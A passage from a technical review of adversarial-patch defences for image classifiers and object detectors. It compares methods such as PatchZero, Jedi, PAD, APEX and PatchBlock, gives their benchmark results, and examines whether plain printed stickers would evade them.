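| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 55.5% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 76.4% |

The classifier scored 81.6% on clean ImageNet pictures, so filling the correct region with a plain colour barely reduced accuracy. The loss came from locating the sticker. Against an adaptive attacker with no limit on the pixels, PatchZero scored 26 points lower than the oracle mask. Xu and colleagues presented their network as robust after repeated rounds of attack and training. It kept most of the accuracy, but knowing the defence still helped the attacker a lot.

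The masks looked very accurate. On RESISC-45, under the attack with the 0.3 limit, they covered 99.8% of the pixels in ordinary patches and 98.8% in adaptive ones, with a precision of 99.1% for both. A patch covering 9% of one of these images is about 77 pixels wide, so the masks missed an average of about 12 pixels in an ordinary patch and about 70 in an adaptive one, which is roughly a strip one pixel wide along one side.

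Accuracy fell by nearly nine points at the same time. Completely missed patches cannot explain this. If only 1.2% of all patch pixels were missed, at most 1.2% of the images could have had a completely missed patch, but accuracy was almost 11 points below the oracle result. So in most of the failures, the mask must have covered most of the patch, and the rest was still enough to mislead the classifier. Xu and colleagues also noticed that missed border pixels mattered, and they enlarge each mask by a few pixels to cover them.

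They describe two other kinds of failure. The network can miss a patch whose texture resembles the background, and even a perfect mask doesn't help when the patch hides the main object.

PatchZero processed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 12 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the classifier alone and 758 minutes for PatchCleanser.

### Stickers that look ordinary

The patches in these tests were mostly strong, noisy patterns. Chen and Wei also trained on "meaningful stickers", an attack that takes an existing, ordinary-looking sticker and searches for the position on a road sign where it does the most harm. The attacker doesn't optimise the sticker's pixels, so there may be no unusual texture to find.

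The locating network has two branches. One traces the patch's edge, where the picture changes abruptly, and the other finds regions that produce abnormally large values deep inside the network. A separate part inpaints the region. The researchers first tried to train everything at once, but locating and inpainting seemed to require conflicting changes to the shared layers. They then trained the parts in turn, starting with the locating network, because a wrong mask would teach the inpainting part to repair the wrong place.

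Chen and Wei tested their defence on 800 German road-sign images with stickers covering 5% of the picture. Meaningful stickers reduced VGG19's accuracy from 97.0% to 35.9%. Local Gradients Smoothing raised it only to 37.0%, while Chen and Wei's defence raised it to 78.3%. Their defence scored higher, 89.5%, on the toaster type of patch. The training images came from the same three attacks as the test images, so these results apply to kinds of sticker seen in training.

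*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures of dogs, flowers or cartoon characters. It uses a YOLOv5 object detector trained to recognise a single class, "patch". The detector draws a box around each patch rather than producing a pixel mask. A box fits an upright rectangle well, but around a tilted or irregular sticker it would include some of the ordinary scene.

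Their main addition concerns training. They assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail. In a sharpened copy of an image, everything has strong fine detail, so the patch stands out less from its surroundings. NAPGuard learns from both versions, and an extra term in the loss penalises differences between the features it computes for them:

extra loss = average of ‖F(x) − F(x − ∇²x)‖²

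Here x is the image, F(x) is the features the network computes from it, and ∇²x measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours. Subtracting ∇²x sharpens the image. When in use, NAPGuard also blurs regions rich in coarse, natural-looking content, but this step adds only about 0.1 points to the average score on naturalistic patches.

### Patches outside the training set

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker can make patches unlike those the network was trained on. Chen and Wei report that their defence becomes much weaker when a patch has an unfamiliar shape or smoother edges.

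NAPGuard's test set illustrates the problem. It contains 25 different patches, but only seven of them appear in the training set, according to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024). Five of the seven are noisy patches from an attack called T-SEA, and two are dog-like patches from an attack called GNAP. By the supplement's figures, the T-SEA patches account for about 92% of the training images.

The next table compares NAPGuard with an ordinary YOLOv5 trained on this set. The scores are AP@0.5, and because the patch is now the object being detected, they measure how well each method locates it.

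| Patches | In the training set | Ordinary YOLOv5 | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, noisy | Five of six | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| GNAP, animals and objects | Two of nine | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| DM-NAP, a dog and cartoon figures | None | 54.5% | 98.7% |
| LAP, a flower and cartoon figures | None | 36.2% | 86.1% |
| AdvTshirt, printed on a shirt | None | 42.1% | 69.5% |

The ordinary detector is nearly perfect on T-SEA patches but finds unfamiliar ones much less reliably. NAPGuard closes most of that gap with the same training images, so how a network is trained can matter as much as the data. The remaining weak spots are hard to predict from a patch's appearance, since one GNAP patch, a penguin, scored only 68.2%.

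Wu and colleagues also report AP scores of zero for PatchZero and for Segment and Complete on all three families of naturalistic patches. However, they did not retrain either method on the new images, because their dataset has boxes but no pixel masks. Both methods also scored close to zero on several of the noisy patches, so the natural appearance cannot fully explain the low scores.

The usual reply to the objection is to train on a wider range of patches, and Zheng and colleagues later built a dataset of 94,000 images that can be used for this. The variety of patches may matter more than the quantity. When Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on one attack and tested it on another, the network trained on the subtlest patches did best. It scored about 81% against the two stronger-looking attacks, almost as well as networks trained on those attacks. Networks trained on the stronger-looking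 patches scored 67% to 72% against the subtle ones, compared with 77% for the network trained on the subtle patches.

### A test with one known patch and nine unknown ones

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the effect of unfamiliar patches more directly. They digitally applied each of ten existing patches to 2,000 ImageNet pictures and 2,000 COCO pictures, with the same number of clean pictures for comparison. They used 60% of the pictures for training and 40% for testing.

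Kumar and Agarwal trained each detector on clean pictures and pictures with one of ten patches. They then tested it on new pictures with that patch and, separately, on pictures with the other nine. The detectors only decide whether a picture contains a patch. In each one, a standard network turns the picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier classifies the picture from those features.

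| Detector and test | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with AdaBoost, familiar patch | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Vision transformer with a linear classifier, unfamiliar patches | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Same transformer detector, unfamiliar patches and added noise | about 74% | about 71% |

If each unfamiliar patch was scored against an equal number of clean pictures, as the split suggests, guessing would give 50%. The best detector for familiar patches was not the best for unfamiliar ones. Results also depended on the training patch. On COCO, the transformer detector averaged 86% on the other nine patches after training on one patch, but only 73% after training on another.

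The noise imitated poor camera images and was absent from the training pictures. It lowered accuracy by five or six points on unfamiliar patches, but only by two or three on familiar ones when VGG16 supplied the features. Noise also made the patches more effective. ResNet-50 assigned the attacker's chosen label to 7% of pictures with a patch alone and to about 30% of pictures with a patch and noise.

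The study supports the objection in its simplest form, since a score of 99% on a familiar patch is little help in predicting the score on a new one. It does not test the usual reply, because no detector was trained on more than one patch. Kumar and Agarwal varied the training pictures in common ways, such as altering their colours and geometry, but the results hardly changed. They did not test a printed patch or an attacker who knew the detector. Because the detectors produce no masks, the study also cannot show whether a segmentation network would outline an unfamiliar patch correctly.

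### Plain stickers are missing from the training data

None of these studies lists plain black and white stickers among its training images. PatchZero and Segment and Complete both trained on optimised patterns. For a separate test, Liu and colleagues also trained on photographs of printed patches with hand-drawn masks, but those patches were optimised too. NAPGuard trained on seven patches designed to hide people from a detector. Chen and Wei's meaningful stickers come closest, because their effect depends on where they are on the sign.

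Self-adversarial training could in principle fill this gap, since it can give the patch any colours, including plain black. But it adjusts each pixel separately to confuse the network, which is more likely to produce noise than an even surface. Liu and colleagues do not report whether it ever produced a plain patch.

Suitable training images should not be hard to make. The attack of Eykholt and colleagues produces a digital design, so an experimenter could generate thousands of stickered signs with exact masks. The network would still have to distinguish a black sticker from the black digits on a speed limit sign, and texture would not help. It would need to learn what each sign normally looks like, perhaps from examples of every sign it has to protect.

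## From 2023: statistical cues that need no attack examples

A network trained to find patches tends to miss those unlike its training examples. From 2023, several groups tried to avoid this by looking for properties that every patch should have, whatever its colours and shape. A defender could measure such a property in an incoming image without collecting example attacks first.

The possible cues follow from how an attacker makes a patch. An optimisation program usually chooses the pixels, so they may vary more than those of a natural surface. The patch comes from outside the scene, so its content should have little to do with its surroundings, and if it was pasted into an image file, its image quality may differ from theirs. A model trained on ordinary images may also be unable to reproduce the patch.

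### High entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, chose entropy, which measures how unpredictable the brightness of a pixel is within a region:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the region's pixels with brightness level k, and the result is in bits. Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50-by-50-pixel squares from natural photographs with squares of the same size from adversarial patches. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked a toaster-type patch during its optimisation. It started as a uniform image, and its entropy soon rose above the natural average and approached that of random noise.

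A small example shows what this cue can find. Each window below has 4 by 4 pixels.

| | Noisy patch | Shaded metal of a sign | Where a black and a white sticker meet | Inside a black sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness levels present | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixels at each level | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| pₖ for each level | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Entropy | 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits | 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits | 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit | 0 bits |

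A defence that marks everything above 2.5 bits would find only the noisy patch. Lowering the threshold would mark the ordinary metal before the stickers, because the stickers score lower than the metal around them. No pattern in pure black and white can exceed 1 bit, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each brightness and not on where they are. Even the chessboard patch that Local Gradients Smoothing erased in the earlier example scores only 1 bit. In a real photograph, shading and camera noise would add brightness levels to both the stickers and the metal.

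Jedi turns this measure into a mask in five steps:

1. Slide a window across the image and record the entropy at each position.
2. Keep only the positions above a threshold, μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from clean images. The defender sets w₁ according to how cautious the defence should be, and w₂ adapts the threshold to the image.
3. Remove scattered spots, which mostly come from natural edges.
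4. Pass the remaining spots to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to fill in the full shape of the patch.
5. Inpaint the resulting region from its boundary inwards.

Jedi therefore needs no examples of what patches look like, but it still relies on prior knowledge. Tarchoun and colleagues trained the autoencoder on simulated masks with likely patch positions, sizes and shapes, and setting the threshold requires typical clean images from the same kind of scene.

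The next table gives the share of patches that each method located with an IoU above 0.5.

| Images and patch | Jedi | Local Gradients Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LaVAN noise | 87.2% | 44.5% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), toaster type | 90.7% | 34.3% |
| CASIA (people indoors), optimised patch | 93.5% | 57.3% |
| INRIA (people outdoors), naturalistic patch | 38.8% | 73.1% |

The last row contradicts the paper's summary, which gives a range of 85.3% to 93.5%. Outdoor scenes contain high-entropy surfaces such as leaves and gravel, and Jedi was also less effective there against ordinary optimised patches. It raised the detector's average precision from 39.6% to 88.2% on the indoor images, but only from 12.2% to 28.0% on the outdoor ones, where the clean score was 53.2%.

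On ImageNet, Jedi raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 under attack from 39.3% to 64.3%. PatchCleanser with 36 masks reached 64.0% in the same test but took about ten times as long. Jedi lacks the certified robustness that PatchCleanser provides.

A mask over a harmless hedge does not necessarily cause a false alarm. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues used Jedi to detect attacks, they compared the classifier's labels before and after inpainting and raised an alert only if the label changed.

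Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to design a patch with low entropy. Their program paused the optimisation at intervals and merged similar colours until the entropy fell below a limit. The resulting patches partly escaped Jedi, but the attack success rate dropped from 64% to 8%. They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area, but acknowledge that this is unproven.

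Zhao and Stamm's black and white road-sign stickers are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial patches need high entropy. Each set only had to work on one sign, whereas Tarchoun and colleagues needed a patch that worked across many images. High entropy may be necessary for a universal patch but not for a sticker designed for one object. *AntiStyler*, which masks pixels with a "random" style, relies on a related cue and might have the same weakness.

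### Mutual information and compression

High entropy alone cannot distinguish a patch from a hedge. Jing and colleagues reasoned that neighbouring parts of a hedge still resemble each other, while a patch has nothing to do with the shirt around it. In PAD, they measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one region reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

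H(A | B) is the entropy that remains in region A once B is known. PAD slides a window over the image and averages the window's mutual information with its neighbors above, below, left and right. In theory, this average should be low for a patch.

However, the published formulas use the average directly as heat and then keep the highest values, which is the reverse of the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe the cue the same way, and their formulas have the same mismatch. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchBlock* that patches have abnormally *high* mutual information.

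The way the methods estimate mutual information could explain this. Wang and colleagues pair each pixel in one window with the pixel at the same position in the other and count how often each pair of values occurs:

I = Σ p(u, v) · log₂ [p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v))]

Suppose window A contains the values 10, 200, 90 and 150, and window B contains 60, 30, 240 and 120. The numbers are unrelated, but every value and every pair occurs exactly once, so each has a share of 1/4. The estimate is then 4 × 1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/16) = 2 bits, the highest possible score for four pixels. With so few samples, chance pairings count as a perfect relationship. A window of 20 by 20 pixels would have only 400 pairs spread over 65,536 possible combinations, so some of this bias should remain.

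If this explanation is right, the maps find noisy patches for much the same reason that Jedi does. A plain sticker gives the opposite result. If every pixel in A has the value 10, there is no uncertainty about A for B to reduce, so the score is 0. A defence that keeps high values would miss the sticker, and one that keeps low values would mark it along with clear sky and blank walls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that flat backgrounds have low mutual information even without an attack.

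PAD's second cue is a difference in compression. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks, converts each block into coefficients for coarse and fine detail, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step size. If the patch and the scene were compressed differently before the attacker combined them, compressing the whole image again should affect them differently.

For example, a coefficient might be 37 in both the patch and the scene. Earlier compression rounded it to 40 in the patch, where the step was 10, and to 36 in the scene, where the step was 6. Recompressing the image with a step of 10 leaves the patch at 40 but changes the scene from 36 to 40. With a step of 6, the scene stays at 36 and the patch changes from 40 to 42. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and measures the squared change in each pixel, averaged over the colour channels.

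The compression cue does not depend on how the patch looks, but it relies on the patch having been pasted into the image digitally. A camera records a printed sticker and its surroundings together and compresses them in the same way, so Jing and colleagues expect the cue to be weaker for printed patches. In several of their digital tests, it was stronger than the mutual information cue. With one common patch and the YOLOv8n detector, mAP was 86.3% with the compression map alone, 78.6% with mutual information alone and 87.5% with both.

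### From a heatmap to an outline

PAD scales the two maps to the same range, averages them and keeps the hottest 20% of values. It then removes small isolated spots and fills small gaps. The result is a rough shape, so PAD takes its outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the regions in a picture. SAM has not learned to recognise patches, so PAD keeps only the regions where hot pixels cover more than half the area.

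This addresses missed border pixels, which had probably reduced PatchZero's accuracy substantially. It works only if SAM segments the patch as a separate region and the heatmap covers enough of it.

Keeping a fixed share of values also means that every image has hot pixels, even one without a patch. Jing and colleagues found that these pixels are usually scattered in clean images, so the clean-up step removes most of them. On three detectors, PAD changed mAP on clean images by less than half a percentage point. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs (2025)* nevertheless lists reliance on fixed thresholds for features such as entropy and semantic consistency as a major shortcoming of existing defences.

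The next table gives Jing and colleagues' recall figures, where a patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. The last row is the average over six patches.

| Patch | Segment and Complete | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, 75 by 75 pixels of noise | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Optimised patch that hides people | 33.7% | 28.9% | 85.9% |
| Naturalistic patches | 5.6% | 33.1% | 65.9% |

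PAD's recall on the individual naturalistic patches ranged from 31.2% to 81.5%, so how well it works depends on what the patch looks like. On DPatch, Jedi found fewer than one patch in ten, yet it raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 52.5% to 94.2%. Covering a small part of this patch may be enough to disable it. Alternatively, Jedi's processing may have changed the whole image. Jing and colleagues attribute a similar effect in photographs of printed patches to the resizing in Jedi's autoencoder.

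### Regions that a model cannot rebuild

Another approach is to learn what ordinary image regions look like and treat everything else as suspicious. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, built NutNet, an autoencoder with about 5,000 parameters. By their count, the segmentation network in Segment and Complete has about a million. NutNet divides a 416×416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13×13 pixels and tries to rebuild each one.

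A network trained only on clean images may learn to copy anything, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore also pasted random noise, stretched into various patterns, onto clean images and trained NutNet to rebuild those images badly. In simplified notation, training reduces:

L = distance(x, E(x)) + |mean of E(x′)| + |variance of E(x′) − 1|

Here x is a clean image, x′ is that image with noise added, and E is the network's output. The first term trains the network to reproduce clean images accurately. The other two push the output for x′ towards noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Training therefore requires synthetic noise but no adversarial patches.

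To locate a patch, NutNet marks each block whose average error exceeds one threshold and each pixel whose error exceeds another. The final mask keeps only the marked pixels that lie inside marked blocks. This avoids the jagged outline of a mask made only from blocks and the stray pixels that the pixel threshold alone would include all over the image.

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet with six detectors. It raised AP from 49.3% to 72.6% against hiding attacks. They also tested appearing attacks, in which the patch makes the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign. Here AP measures how well the detector finds the false object, so a lower score is better. NutNet reduced it from 80.1% to 2.0%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4% and added 8% to the running time.

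A plain sticker is likely to be harder for NutNet to detect. Clean images contain many black areas, such as shadows, tyres and letters, so a network that rebuilds clean images well should also rebuild a flat black block. Recognising that the black area doesn't belong there would require comparing it with its surroundings, but NutNet processes each block separately.

*DIFFender (2023)* uses a diffusion model, which can take the whole scene into account. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so a defender can add random noise to a picture and have the model restore it. Different restorations should vary little over ordinary content and more over a patch. DIFFender uses these differences to locate the patch, then repaints the region.

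*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, a later version of the DIFFender paper, tests restoring the whole image without first locating the patch. At noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, the patch survived the restoration. At 0.7 and 0.9, the restoration damaged the scene's overall structure as well as the patch. DIFFender avoids this trade-off by repainting only the suspicious region.

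DIFFender suggests that the randomness of the diffusion process also helps against attackers. Wang and colleagues object that diffusion models need too much computation for many practical uses. For plain stickers, the approach has an advantage over entropy, because a model that has learned what a stop sign looks like might replace a black rectangle with red paint in some restorations and keep it in others. The differences between restorations would then reveal the sticker.

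### APEX

Wang and colleagues presented APEX (Adversarial Patch EXterminator) at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It combines several earlier ideas and is the most complete recent defence of this kind.

APEX starts from boxes that the object detector would normally discard. The detector first proposes many candidate boxes, then drops those with low confidence, typically below about 0.5, so a person hidden by an attack may still have a discarded box. Wang and colleagues argue that hiding patches push a person's confidence below this cutoff but cannot make it extremely low. APEX therefore crops every candidate person box with a confidence of at least 0.1, merges overlapping boxes and searches each crop separately.

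Cropping prevents what Wang and colleagues call "signal dilution", in which the background obscures the signal from a small patch. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a person whose box measures 60 by 120 pixels covers about 6% of the box. APEX later keeps the hottest 15% of pixels.

| | Whole image, 416 × 416 | Cropped box, 60 × 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pixels | 173,056 | 7,200 |
| Hottest 15% | 25,958 | 1,080 |
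| Largest share of hot pixels that the patch can supply | 400 / 25,958 = 1.5% | 400 / 1,080 = 37% |

The patch can account for more than a third of the hot pixels in the crop, but at most 2% of those in the whole image.

The method depends on the detector first proposing a box. With a limit of 0.1, YOLOv3 proposed boxes for 96.8% of the people in the INRIA images but only 80.9% of those in COCO. The search may never examine a patch on one of the remaining people. Lowering the limit to 0.025 would raise the COCO figure to 93.6% but increase processing time.

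For each crop, APEX computes two heatmaps. The first uses a blurred copy, because blurring weakens fine natural texture while the larger blocks of colour in a patch survive:

blur heat = E · (1 + 0.5 · H)

E is the average mutual information between a small window and its neighbours, and H is the local entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second heatmap looks for unusual edges. At full, half and quarter size, APEX measures the strength G and direction Θ of the brightness gradient and computes:

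boundary heat = a · |ΔΘ| + b · |ΔG|

The Laplacian, Δ, measures how much a value differs from those around it, and a and b are weights. The map therefore responds where an edge starts, stops or changes direction. APEX averages the results from the three sizes, then weights the two heatmaps equally.

APEX's last steps resemble PAD's. It keeps the hottest 15% of pixels, removes small isolated spots and uses SAM to outline regions, but it accepts a region only if hot pixels cover more than 70% of it. It then enlarges the mask slightly and inpaints it. Leaving out the enlargement lowered mAP by one to two percentage points.

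### Would APEX find a plain sticker?

The boundary map was meant to help with patches that resemble their background, and it should also respond to the edge of a plain sticker. But APEX can still miss the sticker when it selects regions. If a flat black sticker is 40 pixels square and the hot pixels form a band 3 pixels wide just inside its edge, the band contains 40² − 34² = 444 of the sticker's 1,600 pixels, or 28%. That is far below the 70% APEX requires, so APEX leaves the sticker in place even if SAM outlines it perfectly.

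A sticker 12 pixels wide would pass, because the same band would cover 75% of it. But the strokes of the letters on a stop sign may be only 6 pixels wide, so the bands from both sides would cover them completely. APEX could then erase the word "STOP" and leave a large sticker in place. In practice, the half-size and quarter-size copies would widen the bands and change the exact limit, but narrow shapes would still pass more easily than broad ones.

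None of the eight attacks in the APEX tests used a few plain stickers. The closest was an infrared attack called QR Code. APEX located 66.4% of its patches and Jedi located 19.3%. A pattern like a QR code is made of many small squares, so much of its area lies near an edge.

### How well APEX locates patches

The next table gives results for AdvPatch, a noisy patch that hides people, and LAP, a naturalistic one. "Located" means an IoU above 0.5, and the mAP figures are for Faster R-CNN.

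| | No defence | Segment and Complete | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, located | – | 37.78% | 48.18% | 68.94% | 82.42% |
| AdvPatch, mAP | 43.82% | 84.15% | 73.81% | 85.49% | 88.46% |
| LAP, located | – | 1.42% | 5.68% | 39.98% | 62.33% |
| LAP, mAP | 18.94% | 48.89% | 56.27% | 57.49% | 65.42% |

APEX located more patches than any other method for each of the eight kinds of patch. Its lead in mAP was much smaller. On AdvPatch, it located more than twice as many patches as Segment and Complete, but its mAP was only about four points higher. On LAP, Segment and Complete raised mAP by 30 points while locating almost none of the patches. Its masks may have disabled many patches without reaching an IoU of 0.5, for example by covering only part of a patch or far too much of the area around it.

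Jing and colleagues report a recall of 85.9% for PAD on one patch from the attack that Wang and colleagues call AdvPatch, compared with 68.9% here. Jing and colleagues define recall more loosely, and the images and settings may also explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues describe recall as a share of the predicted masks, which would normally be precision.

They also removed parts of APEX one at a time. The results for AdvPatch were:

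| Version | Patches located | False positives | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 82.42% | 5.63% | 88.46% |
| Without cropping | 75.66% | 7.92% | 82.59% |
| Without the blur map | 61.90% | 1.31% | 71.36% |
| Without the boundary map | 93.72% | 23.97% | 80.21% |

Wang and colleagues count an image as a false positive if wrongly marked pixels cover more than a set share of its area, and they tested limits of 1%, 3% and 5%.

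Removing the boundary map increased the share of patches located by 11 points but lowered mAP by eight points, because the harm from extra false positives outweighed the benefit of finding more patches. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that precision fell from about 92% to 63%. APEX also located more DM-NAP patches, which are naturalistic, without the boundary map (76.2% instead of 67.8%), but false positives rose from 11.5% to 32.8% and mAP fell by five points.

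Removing the blur map had the opposite effect. False positives almost disappeared, but APEX missed many more patches, and mAP fell by 17 points. Optimising for either recall or false positives alone would therefore lead to a worse version than the full one.

Busy pictures remain difficult. When Wang and colleagues applied AdvPatch to 1,529 paintings of people, APEX reduced the attack success rate from 71.5% to 17.7%, but its false positive rate was 27.5%. Irregular brush strokes can resemble an adversarial pattern, and the detector often failed to propose a box around a painted person.

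### Tuning, speed and informed attackers

Wang and colleagues describe APEX as "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no training on attacks. But they chose its settings by testing 625 combinations and keeping the one with the best F1 score, which requires images with known patches to calculate. The settings changed recall by less than five points but had a large effect on false positives, so a defender with different cameras or scenes might have to tune APEX again.

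Speed is a greater obstacle. APEX took 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one A6000 graphics card, while PAD took 4.2 to 6.1 seconds, Jedi 2.0 to 3.4, and Segment and Complete less than 0.3. Wang and colleagues cut APEX's average to 1.2 seconds by processing different images at the same time on eight cards, but each image still takes about as long to finish. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in seven seconds.

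Wang and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks based on AdvPatch. The first added a penalty for each box the detector still proposed, to prevent APEX from finding a crop to search. The second matched the patch's average colour and colour variation to those of the surrounding area, to weaken the blur map. The third combined the two. APEX restored AP to slightly below the level it reached against ordinary attacks, which they describe as partial robustness.

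The test omits some obvious attacks. Matching the average and variation of the colours does not directly control mutual information, and the formulas include no new term targeting the boundary map. An attacker could also try to make SAM merge the patch with the object behind it. Wang and colleagues report a related failure without an adaptive attack, where a patch shaped like a person led to a wrong outline.

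### PatchBlock, a version for small devices

PatchBlock, published in January 2026, saves computation by locating stickers without outlining them precisely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed it for cameras, robots and other devices with limited computing power. It runs on the CPU while the classifier or detector runs on the GPU.

PatchBlock divides the image into overlapping squares of about 50 by 50 pixels and measures the mutual information between neighbouring squares. It then looks for outliers with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data into smaller groups. An outlier usually ends up alone after a few splits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose each split to separate the data as clearly as possible, which is faster than the usual random splits.

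PatchBlock treats the most unusual 1% of squares as suspicious and simplifies them with singular value decomposition, which expresses each square as a sum of simple patterns ordered by importance. It keeps enough of the most important patterns to retain 85% to 90% of the information and discards the rest. This weakens the patch without blanking the region.

PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet images with the toaster patch from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 77.9%. PatchBlock took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. Jedi took 1.13 seconds in the same comparison and used about three times as much energy.

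The results for person detection are less certain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that AP rose from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA, but these percentages are consistent with test sets of only 14 and 41 cases. The researchers do not report how closely the suspicious squares match the patches, so PatchBlock's accuracy at locating patches is unknown.

An isolation forest can pick out values that are unusually low as well as unusually high. It might therefore find a flat black sticker on a heavily textured surface, which a search for high entropy would miss. It would do worse on a road sign, where most of the surface is also flat and the sticker's low mutual information would not be unusual.

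## Printed stickers in real photographs

Most results so far come from patches that researchers pasted into image files. A pasted patch has sharp edges and exactly the colours the attacker computed. Printing and photographing the patch changes both, so a locator that works on pasted patches may fail on a printed sticker.

### What the printer and the camera change

Printers reproduce the colours of a digital design imperfectly. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares three digital patches with their printed versions and reports that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. That figure counts small differences as well as large ones, so it shows how widespread the changes are but not how much they matter. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a patch printed on standard paper and photographed looked less saturated than the original,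 and its appearance depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. A simple digital imitation of the printed patch performed about as well as the original, but this result did not match the researchers' real-world observations.

Light changes the contrast of a patch as well as its brightness. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, approximate both effects with a short formula:

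relit patch = α · P + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The table shows the formula applied to the chessboard patch from the Local Gradients Smoothing example, assuming that the sharpest edge in the picture is in a sunlit area and keeps a gradient of 1.

| | As designed | Moderate light | Deep shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 1 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.15 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Brightness of the squares | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.23 and 0.47 | 0.07 and 0.13 |
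| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Effect of Local Gradients Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | Erases the patch | Dims it by 78% | Leaves it alone |

Low contrast may weaken the attack too, so the shade that hides a patch from the locator could also make it harmless.

At three times the distance, a sticker covers a ninth as many pixels, and turning it 60 degrees away from the camera roughly halves its width in the image. Once the squares of a fine chessboard pattern appear smaller than a pixel, each pixel records their average. The pattern then becomes flat grey, and a search for sharp texture won't find it.

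The sticker's outline changes as well. A sticker on a shirt bends with the cloth, and a square one seen at an angle no longer looks square, so Segment and Complete's guarantee doesn't cover it. Most of the compression cue that PAD uses should also disappear.

### A true mask with uncertain edges

To measure a locator's accuracy on photographs, someone has to draw the true mask by hand or project it from the attack's digital design. Zhao and Stamm projected the masks for their stickered signs, with small errors in alignment. A hand-drawn mask is also inexact, because a camera pixel at the border can record light from both the sticker and the sign.

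These errors matter most for small stickers. If a hand-drawn outline is one pixel too small on every side, a locator that marks the sticker perfectly would score an IoU of 57² / 59² = 0.93 for a square sticker 59 pixels wide, but 8² / 10² = 0.64 for one 10 pixels wide.

### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released *APRICOT*, the first public set of photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. They designed 60 patches, a circle and a square for each combination of ten objects and three detectors. The patches carry out appearing attacks, which aim to make a detector find an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. To help the patches keep working when photographed, the researchers optimised each one over many random positions, sizes and rotations, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

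Twenty volunteers each received three patches, printed about 25 cm across on matte card. The volunteers photographed them with their phones in at least five public places each, indoors and outdoors, which produced 1,011 photographs. The patch usually fills about 2% of the picture.

The annotations give a box around each patch, its shape, the detector it targets, its apparent angle, and whether the card is bent. About a quarter of the photographs show a bent card. Only 1.5% show a patch turned more than 45 degrees from head-on, so the set is of little use for testing steep angles.

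A bounding box around a square sticker tilted by 45 degrees in the image has twice the sticker's area. Liu and colleagues therefore added pixel masks, hand-drawn by three annotators, and released them as APRICOT-Mask.

Braunegg and colleagues compared the photographs with digital versions of the same patches. The table shows how often each detector reported a false object at a patch designed to attack that detector.

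| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patch size explains part of this drop, because the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image and were usually much larger than the photographed ones. Among patches that covered less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object for 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the photographed ones. It still reported objects of any kind less often for the photographed patches (41%, compared with 80% for the digital ones), but the photographed patches were probably smaller even within this group.

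The "any object" rate may also overstate the attack's success. The detectors often labelled round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as televisions or books, and a harmless printed circle might get the same labels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) includes such a control for vehicles seen from above, and attributes much of the reported success of attacks on detectors in this setting to the presence of any object of similar size. Without this control, a defence can appear to have removed an adversarial effect when it has only removed an object.

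Braunegg and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN to draw boxes around patches they had pasted into ordinary pictures, then tested how well it located the patches in the APRICOT photographs.

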